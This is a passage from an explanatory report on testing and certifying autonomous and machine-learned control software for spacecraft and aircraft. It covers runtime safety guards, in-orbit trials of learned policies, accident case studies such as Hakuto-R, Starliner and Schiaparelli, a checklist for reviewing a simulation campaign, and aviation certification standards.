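"Safe" has to mean that the backup could still prevent an accident from that state. Suppose a robot is flying towards a wall at 0.2 metres per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 0.02 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The network keeps commanding the same speed, and once a second the guard predicts how far the robot will be from the wall at the next check. At 1.3 metres, the predicted distance is 1.1 metres, so the guard allows the command. A second later, the predicted distance is 0.9 metres, which is too short to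 stop in, so the guard brakes immediately and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

The guard fails if its information is wrong. If the position sensor overstates the distance by 20 centimetres, the robot hits the wall at about 6 centimetres per second. It also hits the wall if the fans brake 20 per cent less strongly than the guard's model predicts. A guard that shares a sensor with the network may therefore miss a sensor fault that caused the network's error.

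The team could add a safety margin, but then the guard would interrupt more good commands. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that a Simplex guard can give the network freedom only within the region where engineers have certified the backup controller. Other guards, called safety filters, adjust commands instead of switching controllers. They can chatter, meaning the command keeps jumping back and forth.

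The backup may also fail. Engineers normally prove in advance that it is safe, so it has to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. This guarantee holds only if the real aircraft behave like the model.

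Designers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the network. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) says the backup stays in charge permanently in the traditional design, and proposes switching back and retraining the network during operation. But if the network retrains itself, the software is no longer locked. On InnoCube, the decision is left to an operator, who has to reset the system after the guard intervenes. A spacecraft like Autonomy-1, which is meant to receive no commands, would need an onboard rule for when to switch back.

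A guard makes testing easier because engineers can replace the network with a program that issues the worst commands they can devise. If the guard keeps the simulated vehicle safe under all of them, the case for safety depends much less on the network. The mission still depends on the network to perform tasks the guard does not, such as docking.

### Four tests in orbit

On three recent flights, a learned policy controlled a vehicle in orbit. On a fourth flight, Shield AI (2026) ran its autonomy software, Hivemind, on a NOVI Space satellite. SAFE, a program from the simulation company Sedaro, approved the commands. Shield AI does not say whether the version of Hivemind that flew had learned its decisions from data.

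| Test | Running time | Guard | Did it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeLaR on InnoCube | Up to 15 minutes per experiment | Switches the network off if a limit is exceeded | No |
| Naval Research Laboratory on Astrobee | About 7 minutes | Returns control to the standard controller if the position error is too large | Once |
| AFRL on a CubeSat | Within one orbit | Two systems in shadow mode | It could not |
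| Shield AI on NOVI's satellite | 24 hours | SAFE approves commands | Not reported |

InnoCube launched in January 2025 with a conventional controller. The team later uploaded the network and first used it on 30 October. In December, the further-trained version performed seven manoeuvres in one experiment, six of them the same 120-degree turn. It came within 1 degree of the target on every axis each time and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. It took 44 to 96 seconds to settle (66 on average), compared with 14 to 38 seconds (34 on average) in a simulation of the same manoeuvres.

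The training simulator did not model some behaviours of the real reaction wheels. After being switched on, each wheel took a random time of up to 20 seconds to respond. At low speeds the wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands. In one manoeuvre this happened twice in a row, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The network had never trained on these faults, but it still reached the target.

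InnoCube's conventional controller met the 1-degree criterion in only three of seven manoeuvres. This is weak evidence that learned control is better, because the satellite's original mission never required accuracy better than 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned the controller to do better. InnoCube also measured its turns with gyroscopes alone, so if they drifted, the satellite could have been pointing further from its target than recorded.

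The guard monitored wheel speed, rotation and other readings. If it had intervened, InnoCube would have stopped controlling its orientation and drifted. Drifting is safe for this satellite because solar panels on all its long sides give it enough power while it tumbles, but a lander close to the ground has no equivalent safe state.

Astrobee was already aboard the station when its network took control on 27 May 2025. It undocked, turned in both directions and moved half a metre, but its first attempt to dock failed. The position error exceeded its limit, and the software switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they suspect the robot had lost track of its position. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded while the radio link was down.

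During undocking, the robot stopped short of its half-metre target, whereas in NASA's simulator it had gone slightly too far. Both results were within the permitted error. The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller in simulation and on the ground, and its flight results were worse than the standard controller's simulated results. The learned policy's main benefit so far is that engineers can train a new behaviour in minutes to hours.

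AFRL also uploaded its network after launch, and reported in July 2026 that the network had steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions. Of the two guards, the watchdog detects situations that engineers have not verified, and the guardrail checks whether the spacecraft is approaching a safety limit. AFRL has not published pointing-error measurements or a comparison with simulation.

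Shield AI reports that the satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved, or about one every eight minutes. The commands balanced the demands of photography, battery charge and pointing across six satellites, five of which were virtual. The company does not report how many commands SAFE rejected, which would help readers judge both programs. It also does not compare the flight with simulation or state when Hivemind was installed, but it describes the test as proof that satellites not designed for autonomy can use the software, which suggests that Hivemind was uploaded after launch.

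### Simulating the options on board

SAFE uses a simulator on the satellite. Sedaro had already tested one on a NOVI satellite, in a demonstration it announced in March 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Brings Its Autonomy Solution To Space Domain*. After engineers uploaded the software, the on-board computer ran 150 simulations of the satellite's orbit, control system and power supply at more than 200 times real speed, fast enough to simulate a 90-minute orbit in 27 seconds.

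The satellite starts from its current measurements, such as battery charge and orientation. It simulates one option, perhaps taking a photograph now, and checks whether the battery would fall too low. It then simulates the alternatives from the same starting point and picks the best one that stays within its limits. In a second experiment in 2026, Sedaro's software used this approach to raise the rate at which the satellite started contact with the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points.

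NASA planned a simpler version for ASTRA. *ASTRA* (Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) describes a first release that only monitored the satellite. The second release was to forecast the battery's charge and switch off the least important equipment if the forecast showed the charge falling too low.

On-board simulation helps when familiar conditions occur in an unfamiliar combination. If the battery is weak and a ground contact is late, the satellite can simulate that combination, even if no run before launch included it. But it can't predict an effect that is missing from its model. Using a simulator that omitted InnoCube's wheel delays, the satellite would have approved a turn that then started 20 seconds late. On-board simulation can reduce f in the earlier bound, the failure probability in situations the simulator represents, but it does little to reduce q, the chance of meeting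 a situation the simulator doesn't represent.

The satellite can reduce the danger from those situations by also checking its predictions. If the simulator forecast a charge of 70 per cent and the battery is at 60, the model is probably wrong, and the satellite can switch to a more cautious mode. This only works if the error shows up before it does serious harm. Twenty-seven seconds is also far too long for a lander that has to avoid a boulder. The simulator is now flight software, so the team has to test it as well.

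### Short demonstrations and long missions

The InnoCube and Astrobee flights show that a policy trained only in simulation can control a real vehicle in space, even when the hardware malfunctions, but they provide little evidence about reliability. In its two main sets of tests, LeLaR succeeded in all 13 manoeuvres. If these were independent and typical of a mission, the zero-failure rule would put the failure rate below about 21 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Six of them were the same turn, made within a quarter of an hour, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

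If nothing went wrong during Hivemind's 24 hours of operation and failures occur at a constant rate, the same confidence level supports only a claim of fewer than one failure every eight hours. To support a claim of less than one failure in two years, the satellite would have to run for about six years without failing.

Short tests can also leave out slow tasks. Reaction wheels gradually gain speed as they counteract small disturbances, and a satellite has to slow them down before they reach their limit. LeLaR's original network used electromagnets for this, in manoeuvres that lasted more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). But the early tests had to fit into radio contacts of about 12 minutes, and later ones had a 15-minute limit for safety and to save power, so the team flew only the part of the network that controls the wheels. A satellite that runs for months also needs the part that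 controls the electromagnets, which Djebko and colleagues plan to test in longer experiments.

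## Situations that simulation campaigns have missed

Passing more simulated missions does not change q, the chance that the real mission brings a situation outside the simulator. Accident reports are the best public evidence of those situations. The five cases here have different main causes, though most had more than one cause. The last case, which involves cars, is included because a fleet can fail in a way that a single spacecraft can't.

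### A crater rim on the new route

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in Atlas Crater on the Moon. A laser rangefinder measured the lander's height above the ground. The software also estimated the height using an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration. The two figures agreed until the lander crossed the crater's rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured height rose by the same amount.

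The software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from its own estimate. SpaceNews reports that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, called this a deliberate choice to protect the lander against a broken sensor. But the rangefinder was working, and from then on the software ignored it. When the estimated height reached zero, the lander was upright, descending at less than 1 metre per second, and about 5 kilometres above the surface. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed enough fuel for another 83 minutes to reach the ground. It continued at about that speed until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

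The cliff accounts for only about 3 of the 5 kilometres. ispace did not explain the rest in its announcement, but an IMU's estimate drifts when no other sensor corrects it.

According to ispace (2023), the company had run numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the route to its new landing site. It had planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but moved the site after the critical design review in February 2021 to offer more to customers with equipment on board. Draper, an American engineering company, developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

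A single simulated descent over an elevation map of the new route would probably have exposed the problem, and lunar orbiters had already mapped the rim. The team could also have found it without a simulator, by plotting the height the rangefinder should measure at each point on the path and comparing the largest jump with the filter's limit. Moving the site changed the terrain under the descent, so simulation results for the old site no longer applied, even if the code stayed the same.

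The filter also needed a test that engineers can easily overlook, in which the simulated sensor works correctly but the software's estimate is wrong. The more obvious test is to break the sensor and check that the software rejects its readings. Both tests produce the same disagreement between sensor and estimate, so the filter rejects the sensor either way, and when the estimate is wrong, it discards the only good measurement.

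### A clock that was 11 hours wrong

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station and first flew it to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. The spacecraft was supposed to copy the mission time from its Atlas V rocket during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. The software lacked the requirement to wait for that phase, so Starliner copied the time too early and its clock was wrong by 11 hours.

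After separating from the rocket, Starliner followed the wrong part of its schedule and skipped the engine burn that should have put it in orbit. Radio interference made it harder for controllers to step in. The spacecraft still reached orbit but used too much fuel to dock with the station, and Boeing brought it home after two days.

A simulation that begins at separation is unlikely to find this error, because the test script has to supply a starting mission time and an engineer will naturally enter the correct one. To find the error, the run has to begin during the countdown and continue without a reset until the first burn. The simulated rocket also has to supply a wrong time before the terminal count, as the real one did. If an engineer has simplified the simulated rocket to supply the correct time throughout, even a complete run will pass. Engineers can avoid that simplification by connecting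 the spacecraft's computer to the rocket's own electronics or by replaying data recorded from a real countdown.

While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched its software for other errors and found one that might have been worse. Before re-entry, the spacecraft splits into a crew module, which lands, and a service module, which has to move out of the way. The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* explains that the crew module controls all the service module's thrusters while the two are attached. Controllers in the service module then take over. They need a different valve map, the table that links each command to a valve, but the software used the same map before and after separation.

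With the wrong map, the service module could have bumped into the crew module, destabilising it or damaging its heat shield. NASA's safety advisory panel warned of a potential "catastrophic spacecraft failure", while Boeing said the outcome was unclear. According to SpaceNews, engineers found the error late on 21 December and uploaded corrected, reverified code about three hours before landing the next morning. They could do this only because Starliner's software could be updated in flight. Jim Chilton, who ran Boeing's space and launch business, doubted that anyone would have found the error without the clock problem.

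The mistake was found quickly, which suggests that testing for it before launch would have been practical. The test could have been as simple as commanding each thruster in both configurations and checking which valve opened. It would have needed the real controllers or an accurate emulator (a program that imitates the hardware), because an emulator with the wrong valve map would repeat the mistake.

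A joint NASA and Boeing review team set out 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. According to NASA's summary, these included better end-to-end testing, with simulators or emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover such problems, and checks of the software whenever the hardware design changes. NASA does not list the runs Boeing made before launch, so it is unclear how much of each sequence they covered. The errors had also got past the code reviews meant to catch them before testing, and Boeing decided to reverify all of the roughly one million lines of code.

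### Protection that kept the radio off

Starfish Space's Otter 24C launched on 1 October 2026. *Первая в истории стыковка спутников на орбите* (Кадук, 2026) describes the plan for the 335-kilogram spacecraft to approach and inspect four dead American satellites over two years. Its operators lost contact about a month after launch, while they were still checking its systems, and the $15 million NASA mission ended.

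The cause established so far is an error in the fault protection. *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰* (林, 2026) reports that it kept the radio off, so nobody could restore two-way contact. *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) reports that Starfish, NASA and the satellite company Astro Digital have concluded that they can't recover the spacecraft. What triggered the fault protection and what Starfish had simulated are not yet public, so nobody outside the investigation can name a test that would certainly have caught the error.

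Switching off a radio can be a sensible response to a low battery or an overheating transmitter, as long as something later switches it back on. When LADEE's fault protection wrongly switched off the spacecraft's reaction wheels, the radio still worked, so operators could correct the mistake.

CAPSTONE, a small lunar satellite, twice recovered from radio trouble without help from the ground. In July 2022, operators sent it a badly formatted command that disabled the radio. NASA found that a flight software fault had kept the spacecraft's fault detection from rebooting the radio immediately, as it should have. Other on-board software eventually restored contact. In January 2023, CAPSTONE stopped receiving commands but continued to send telemetry. NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023) reports that the problem cleared after 11 days, when the spacecraft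 was rebooted by its command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives and resets the spacecraft if it runs out.

A team can look for dead ends of this kind by setting a condition that every simulated mission must meet, such as "the radio is on again within 24 hours, with no help from the ground". It then triggers each fault response in each of the spacecraft's modes. With 40 responses and 6 modes, that takes 240 runs. If each run covers three simulated days at ten times real speed, 240 processor cores can finish them in about seven hours. The team should repeat the cases that affect the radio on real hardware, because a real radio may not restart as readily as a simulated one.

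A command-loss timer would not suit Autonomy-1. AstroForge intends to send the spacecraft nothing, so the timer would run out even if the spacecraft were healthy. One alternative is to restart the radio at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong.

### A negative altitude above Mars

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars in 2016 to practise landing there. Its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing, briefly rotating faster than its inertial measurement unit (IMU) could measure. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) traces the consequences in *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of the inquiry he chaired.

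The IMU set a flag when its reading reached the limit. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, but it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

The swinging soon died away, and the lander hung almost straight under its parachute. Its radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn that distance into a height, the software allowed for the estimated tilt:

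height = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so for a radar beam pointing straight down from 3.7 kilometres, the formula gives a height of about −3.6 kilometres, which is below the ground.

Schiaparelli's software detected that the radar and the IMU disagreed. After more than five seconds, it accepted the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible. The software did not check whether the tilt was plausible. It calculated a negative height, which met the condition for dropping the parachute and, soon afterwards, the condition for switching off the thrusters. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of about 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

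Before Schiaparelli's launch, engineers ran Monte Carlo simulations of the whole descent, but two of their detailed models were wrong. The parachute model left out sideways movement and changes in the canopy's area as it inflated. The IMU model, written by the main contractor instead of the IMU's supplier, had the saturation flag staying on for 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, that adds an error of only about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees takes just over a second to build up. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the 15-millisecond figure had been right.

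Hardware tests didn't reveal the mistake either. The test bench included an IMU, but engineers couldn't feed simulated motion into it, so they used it only to check the wiring and the signs of its readings. When the unit was delivered, nobody measured how long the flag lasted, and nobody tested the unit's behaviour at the limit afterwards.

Spinning the IMU on a rotating table beyond its limit and timing the flag would have shown that the 15-millisecond figure was wrong. To find the problem in simulation, the team would have had to vary the flag's duration as well as make the lander swing harder, because the simulated flag would otherwise still have cleared after 15 milliseconds. The project cancelled a more elaborate test, which would have dropped the lander from high altitude. According to the inquiry, that test would not have reproduced the violent motion, because the parachute would have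 opened below the speed of sound.

Before the crash, the team's simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, but nobody investigated what would happen if those conditions got worse. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own parachute model, and the rotation rate exceeded the IMU's limit in a significant number of runs. The inquiry judged that such rates were to be expected, given NASA's earlier wind tunnel tests and flights.

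On both Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, the software correctly detected a disagreement between the altimeter and its own estimate, and the altimeter was right both times. Software can't determine which of two sources is wrong from their disagreement alone, so it needs something else to check them against. For Schiaparelli, the inquiry recommended checks as basic as rejecting a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within one second. In the inquiry's view, the lander could still have landed after the IMU error if it had suitable backup modes that used its radar to work out which way was down.

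### One blackout, one queue

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they occasionally request a confirmation check before continuing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested checks at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

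Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It says it had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It does not say what it had simulated.

Simulating one car at a dark traffic signal, even a million times, would not have revealed this problem if the simulator answered every request promptly. Suppose a team of operators can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 20 minutes. This calculation can be done in a spreadsheet, but someone has to think of including the operators in the system under test.

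Blocked cars can also block one another. According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. The next level of testing would therefore put many simulated cars on the same streets, with one queue for all of them.

The blackout also makes fleet data harder to use as evidence. Many of the 7,000 crossings shared the same backlog, so as evidence about the delays it caused, they are closer to a single trial than to 7,000 independent ones.

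Waymo responded by updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. AstroForge, which wants to operate many mining probes at once, could face a similar problem if a solar storm put them all into safe mode and they needed the same few ground antennas.

### A checklist for reviewing a campaign

The questions below are for someone reviewing a simulation campaign before the team locks the software. They come from these cases and the Schiaparelli inquiry's recommendations.

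| Question | Evidence to ask for | Case |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed since the team last reviewed its test plan? | A list of changes to the site, route, hardware and settings, with the runs repeated for each | Hakuto-R |
| Does at least one run cover the whole mission without a reset? | A log that starts before launch and ends after the last critical event | Starliner |
| Which starting values do the test scripts set? | For each value, a test in which the vehicle has to obtain it as it will in flight | Starliner |
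| Which hardware have the tests replaced with a model or emulator? | A comparison with the delivered unit, preferably by its supplier | Starliner, Schiaparelli |
| Can every fault response end without help from the ground? | Runs that trigger each response in each mode and continue for days | Otter 24C |
| What happens when a correct sensor disagrees with a wrong estimate? | Runs with an error in the estimate and none in the sensor | Hakuto-R, Schiaparelli |
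| What does each sensor do beyond its limit? | Measurements on the delivered unit, including how long it takes to recover | Schiaparelli |
| Which runs came closest to a limit, even if they passed? | Further runs that make those conditions worse | Schiaparelli |
| How does the software handle impossible values? | Runs with a negative altitude or a sudden jump in position | Schiaparelli |
| What do all the vehicles share? | A calculation or simulation in which they all need it at once | Waymo |

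A reviewer with only one day should start by checking the list of changes and the values set by test scripts. Both checks need little more than documents, and they could have led reviewers to ask the right questions about Hakuto-R and Starliner.

Following up the runs closest to a limit takes more work. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommends changing each input by a fixed amount and recording how much the result changes. Engineers then set the most influential inputs to the worst values they expect in flight and run them together. Random sampling rarely produces such a combination. If a lander swings fastest when four independent inputs are all in the worst 5 per cent of their ranges, each random run has a 1 in 160,000 chance of drawing that combination. A campaign of 10,000 runs has about a 6 per cent chance of including it, while an engineer can test it directly in one run.

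Such a run shows whether the vehicle would survive the combination. If not, the team can estimate how likely the combination is before paying for a heavier or more expensive design.

### Hindsight and missing counts

Every test suggested here seems like little work now that the fault is known. Before launch, it would have been one of thousands of possible tests. If a team can think of 5,000 tests that each take an hour on its only hardware rig, running them all takes 208 days. It is fairer to ask whether someone who did not know the outcome had a good reason to choose the test.

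The case against the Hakuto-R campaign is strong by this standard, because ispace knew it had moved the landing site from a plain to a crater. The case against Schiaparelli's campaign is also strong, because the team had seen high rotation rates in its own simulations and could have drawn on NASA's experience with supersonic parachutes. Starliner's clock depended on a connection between two companies' vehicles, which is an obvious place to test. Waymo's case is harder to judge, because its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts and its account doesn't show that anyone had seen a backlog before. Too little is public about Otter 24C to judge it.

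These cases also can't show how often simulation misses a fault. Investigators write reports about losses, while a fault that an engineer finds and fixes in simulation usually leaves only an entry in the company's bug tracker. A campaign that catches 5 of 10 serious faults and one that catches 995 of 1,000 both miss five, so the accident reports could look identical.

Few published counts would settle this. ispace mentions numerous simulations without saying how many faults they exposed, and the Schiaparelli inquiry lists the causes of the crash but not the problems engineers had already fixed. LADEE's published defect count came from inspections, not simulated missions. NASA reported 61 actions for Starliner, but these were remedies rather than faults.

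Missed faults also go uncounted when they do no harm. Jan Woerner, ESA's director general at the time, said in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) that had the landing succeeded, the agency would probably not have identified the other weak spots. A lander that touches down safely may have the same poor parachute model as one that crashes, and nobody will investigate it. Starliner's valve error was found only because another error had prompted a search. The public record therefore understates both how many faults simulation catches and how many it misses.

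A team can estimate how many faults it has missed by having two groups test the same release separately. Suppose one group finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the faults, there are 50 in total. Together the groups have found 46, so about 4 remain unfound. This estimate is usually too low, because faults that are hard for one group to find tend to be hard for the other. If both groups use the same simulator, the estimate also leaves out every fault that the simulator can't reproduce.

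## What certification standards require before software is frozen

Software standards list the evidence a team must produce before it freezes a release. They cover how thoroughly the team checks the software against its requirements, which checks must run on the real computer, and who reviews the results. They rarely name the scenarios the team has to simulate, and none would have directed ispace's engineers to simulate a particular crater rim.

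### Criticality and coverage in aircraft

Most airliner software follows DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software error could have on the aircraft. The severity of that effect sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the team has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
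|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | No minimum |

Many objectives depend on tracing. Engineers link each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to code and tests. They follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

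The last column of the table sets the minimum code coverage, which aviation engineers call structural coverage. Here is a simplified version of the rule by which an Airbus A320 decided that it had landed and could raise the panels on its wings that help it stop:

raise the panels if (left leg compressed AND right leg compressed) OR wheels turning fast

At level C, one test in which the panels rise is enough. Level B needs another in which they stay down. Level A needs at least four, so that each condition changes the outcome on its own:

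| Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels turning fast | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

Testing all eight combinations would take only a few more tests than level A requires. For a decision with ten conditions, level A requires as few as 11 tests out of 1,024 combinations.

In September 1993, an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Its left landing gear touched down about nine seconds after its right. The wheels slid on the water and turned too slowly for the software to register a landing, so the spoiler panels stayed down at first. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. All four tests in the table would have passed, because the code did what its requirement specified. Jacklin (2015), in *Survey of Verification and Validation Techniques for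 Small Satellite Software Development*, notes that DO-178C omits validation because it assumes the requirements are already complete and correct. He adds that, in practice, verified code often does the wrong thing because it was designed to.

### What simulation may show

Under DO-178C, a team may run many tests on an emulator or an ordinary computer if it accounts for how these differ from the flight computer. Some tests still have to run on the flight computer itself.

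DO-331, a supplement from the same year, is for teams that draw their control logic as models, as LADEE's team did. Simulating a model can show that it meets the requirements its designers worked from and that its algorithms are accurate, but not that the code will fit the flight computer's memory and meet its deadlines. The requirements also have to be written separately from the model, or the team would be comparing the model with itself.

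NASA's rules are in NPR 7150.2D (2022), which sorts software into classes, from crewed spacecraft down to office programs. Teams may qualify flight software only with simulators they have validated and accredited, meaning that someone responsible has accepted the simulator for that use. NASA-STD-7009's grades can inform the decision to accredit. Safety-critical code needs the same coverage as level A, even on uncrewed spacecraft.

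European space projects use standards from ECSS, a body formed by ESA, national agencies and industry. ECSS revised both of its main software standards in 2025. Suppliers must validate software by testing it, unless they can justify using analysis, inspection or design review instead. Software in the highest of the four criticality categories requires level A coverage.

| Standard | What simulation may show | What needs other evidence |
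|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | How the code behaves, if the team accounts for differences from the flight computer | Behaviour that depends on the flight computer; tracing; code reviews |
| DO-331 (2011) | That a model meets the requirements behind it | Fit with the flight computer; tracing; the requirements themselves |
| NPR 7150.2D (2022) | That flight software meets its requirements, if the simulator is accredited | Tracing; code coverage; configuration audits |
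| ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 and ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2 (2025) | Test results, if the test environment represents the real one | Timing analysis; code coverage; design reviews |

None of these standards sets a minimum number of simulated missions. A team could meet DO-178C with carefully chosen tests and no Monte Carlo campaign. Figures such as the 99.865 per cent success rate come from the requirements for a particular vehicle.

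### Why aviation certifies the process

Aviation regulators judge software mainly by how a team developed and checked it, because testing alone can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Inspectors can check whether the team traced its requirements, reviewed its code and explained every failed test. DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to its levels, so an analyst adding up the failure rates of an aircraft's pumps and valves has no figure to enter for level A software.

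The accident record supports this approach up to a point. Airliners have used such software for decades, and very few accidents have involved code that departed from its specification. Errors in the specification have done more harm. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that was working as specified repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor.

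It is much less clear how much the extra work at higher levels improves reliability. Regulators allow hazardous failures about once in ten million hours and catastrophic ones about once in a billion, a hundredfold difference. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, plus stricter coverage and more independent checks. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown that they make software a hundred times more reliable.

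### Where learned components fit badly

The process assumes that people can write down what each part of a program should do. For a network that finds a runway in a camera image, engineers can write "locate the runway to within 5 metres", but they can't break this down into requirements for individual weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, since one test runs the whole network. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing standards for such gaps, and the FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems.

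For a neural network, the training data partly replace detailed requirements. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects the team to show that its data cover the operating domain, test the network on separate data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new inputs.

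Such a bound can be much weaker than an aircraft needs. Suppose a network finds the runway correctly in all of 10,000 independent test images. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so this bound would still allow about 11 errors an hour. The rest of the system has to make single errors harmless, perhaps by comparing successive images or checking the result against satellite navigation. Comparing successive images won't help if the errors share a cause, such as glare that lasts for the whole approach.

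### Machine-learning guidance in late 2026

EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much they involve people. Level 1 is assistance to a human, level 2 is cooperation under human oversight, and level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. Autonomy-1 would be level 3 if it were an aircraft.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. They cover levels 1 and 2 and include supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without them. Reinforcement learning is due to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will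 apply the rules to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to level 3, including operations with no human present. The comment period ended in August.

Earlier EASA guidance assumes a locked model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the model is trained on the ground and that assurance work concentrates on the fixed version that will fly. EASA also planned to begin with supervised learning and to exclude software at the two highest criticality levels.

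EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are jointly writing the proposed industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the draft covers supervised models that do not adapt in operation, up to level C, and explicitly rules out online learning. The first issue does not cover security or human factors. The Air Current also describes the first version as covering only frozen models.

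SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. EUROCAE's WG-114 now lists it as a draft due on 31 December. A report on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Until then, the standard would not cover policies like those on InnoCube and Astrobee, even if they flew on an aircraft with their weights locked.

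The draft adds a second set of steps to the usual development process. The team specifies what the model must do, prepares the data, and trains and tests the model. The team then turns the model into flight code, checks that the code performs as well as the trained model, and follows DO-178C for the rest.

In the United States, the FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software is only level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. The agreement is a useful precedent for advisory software, but it doesn't establish what evidence the FAA would require for a network that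 steers the aircraft.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The agency will approve learned models first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that a system that keeps learning may get worse and weaken its original safety case. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA wants experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before it considers scheduled passenger flights.

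Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, which it considers too focused on the development process and not enough on the finished model. It wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed version, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The agency is therefore asking for more direct measurement of networks than of ordinary code, for which it accepts DO-178C's process evidence. This is a reasonable response to the gaps in tracing and coverage, though very low failure rates are as hard to measure for a network as for any other software.

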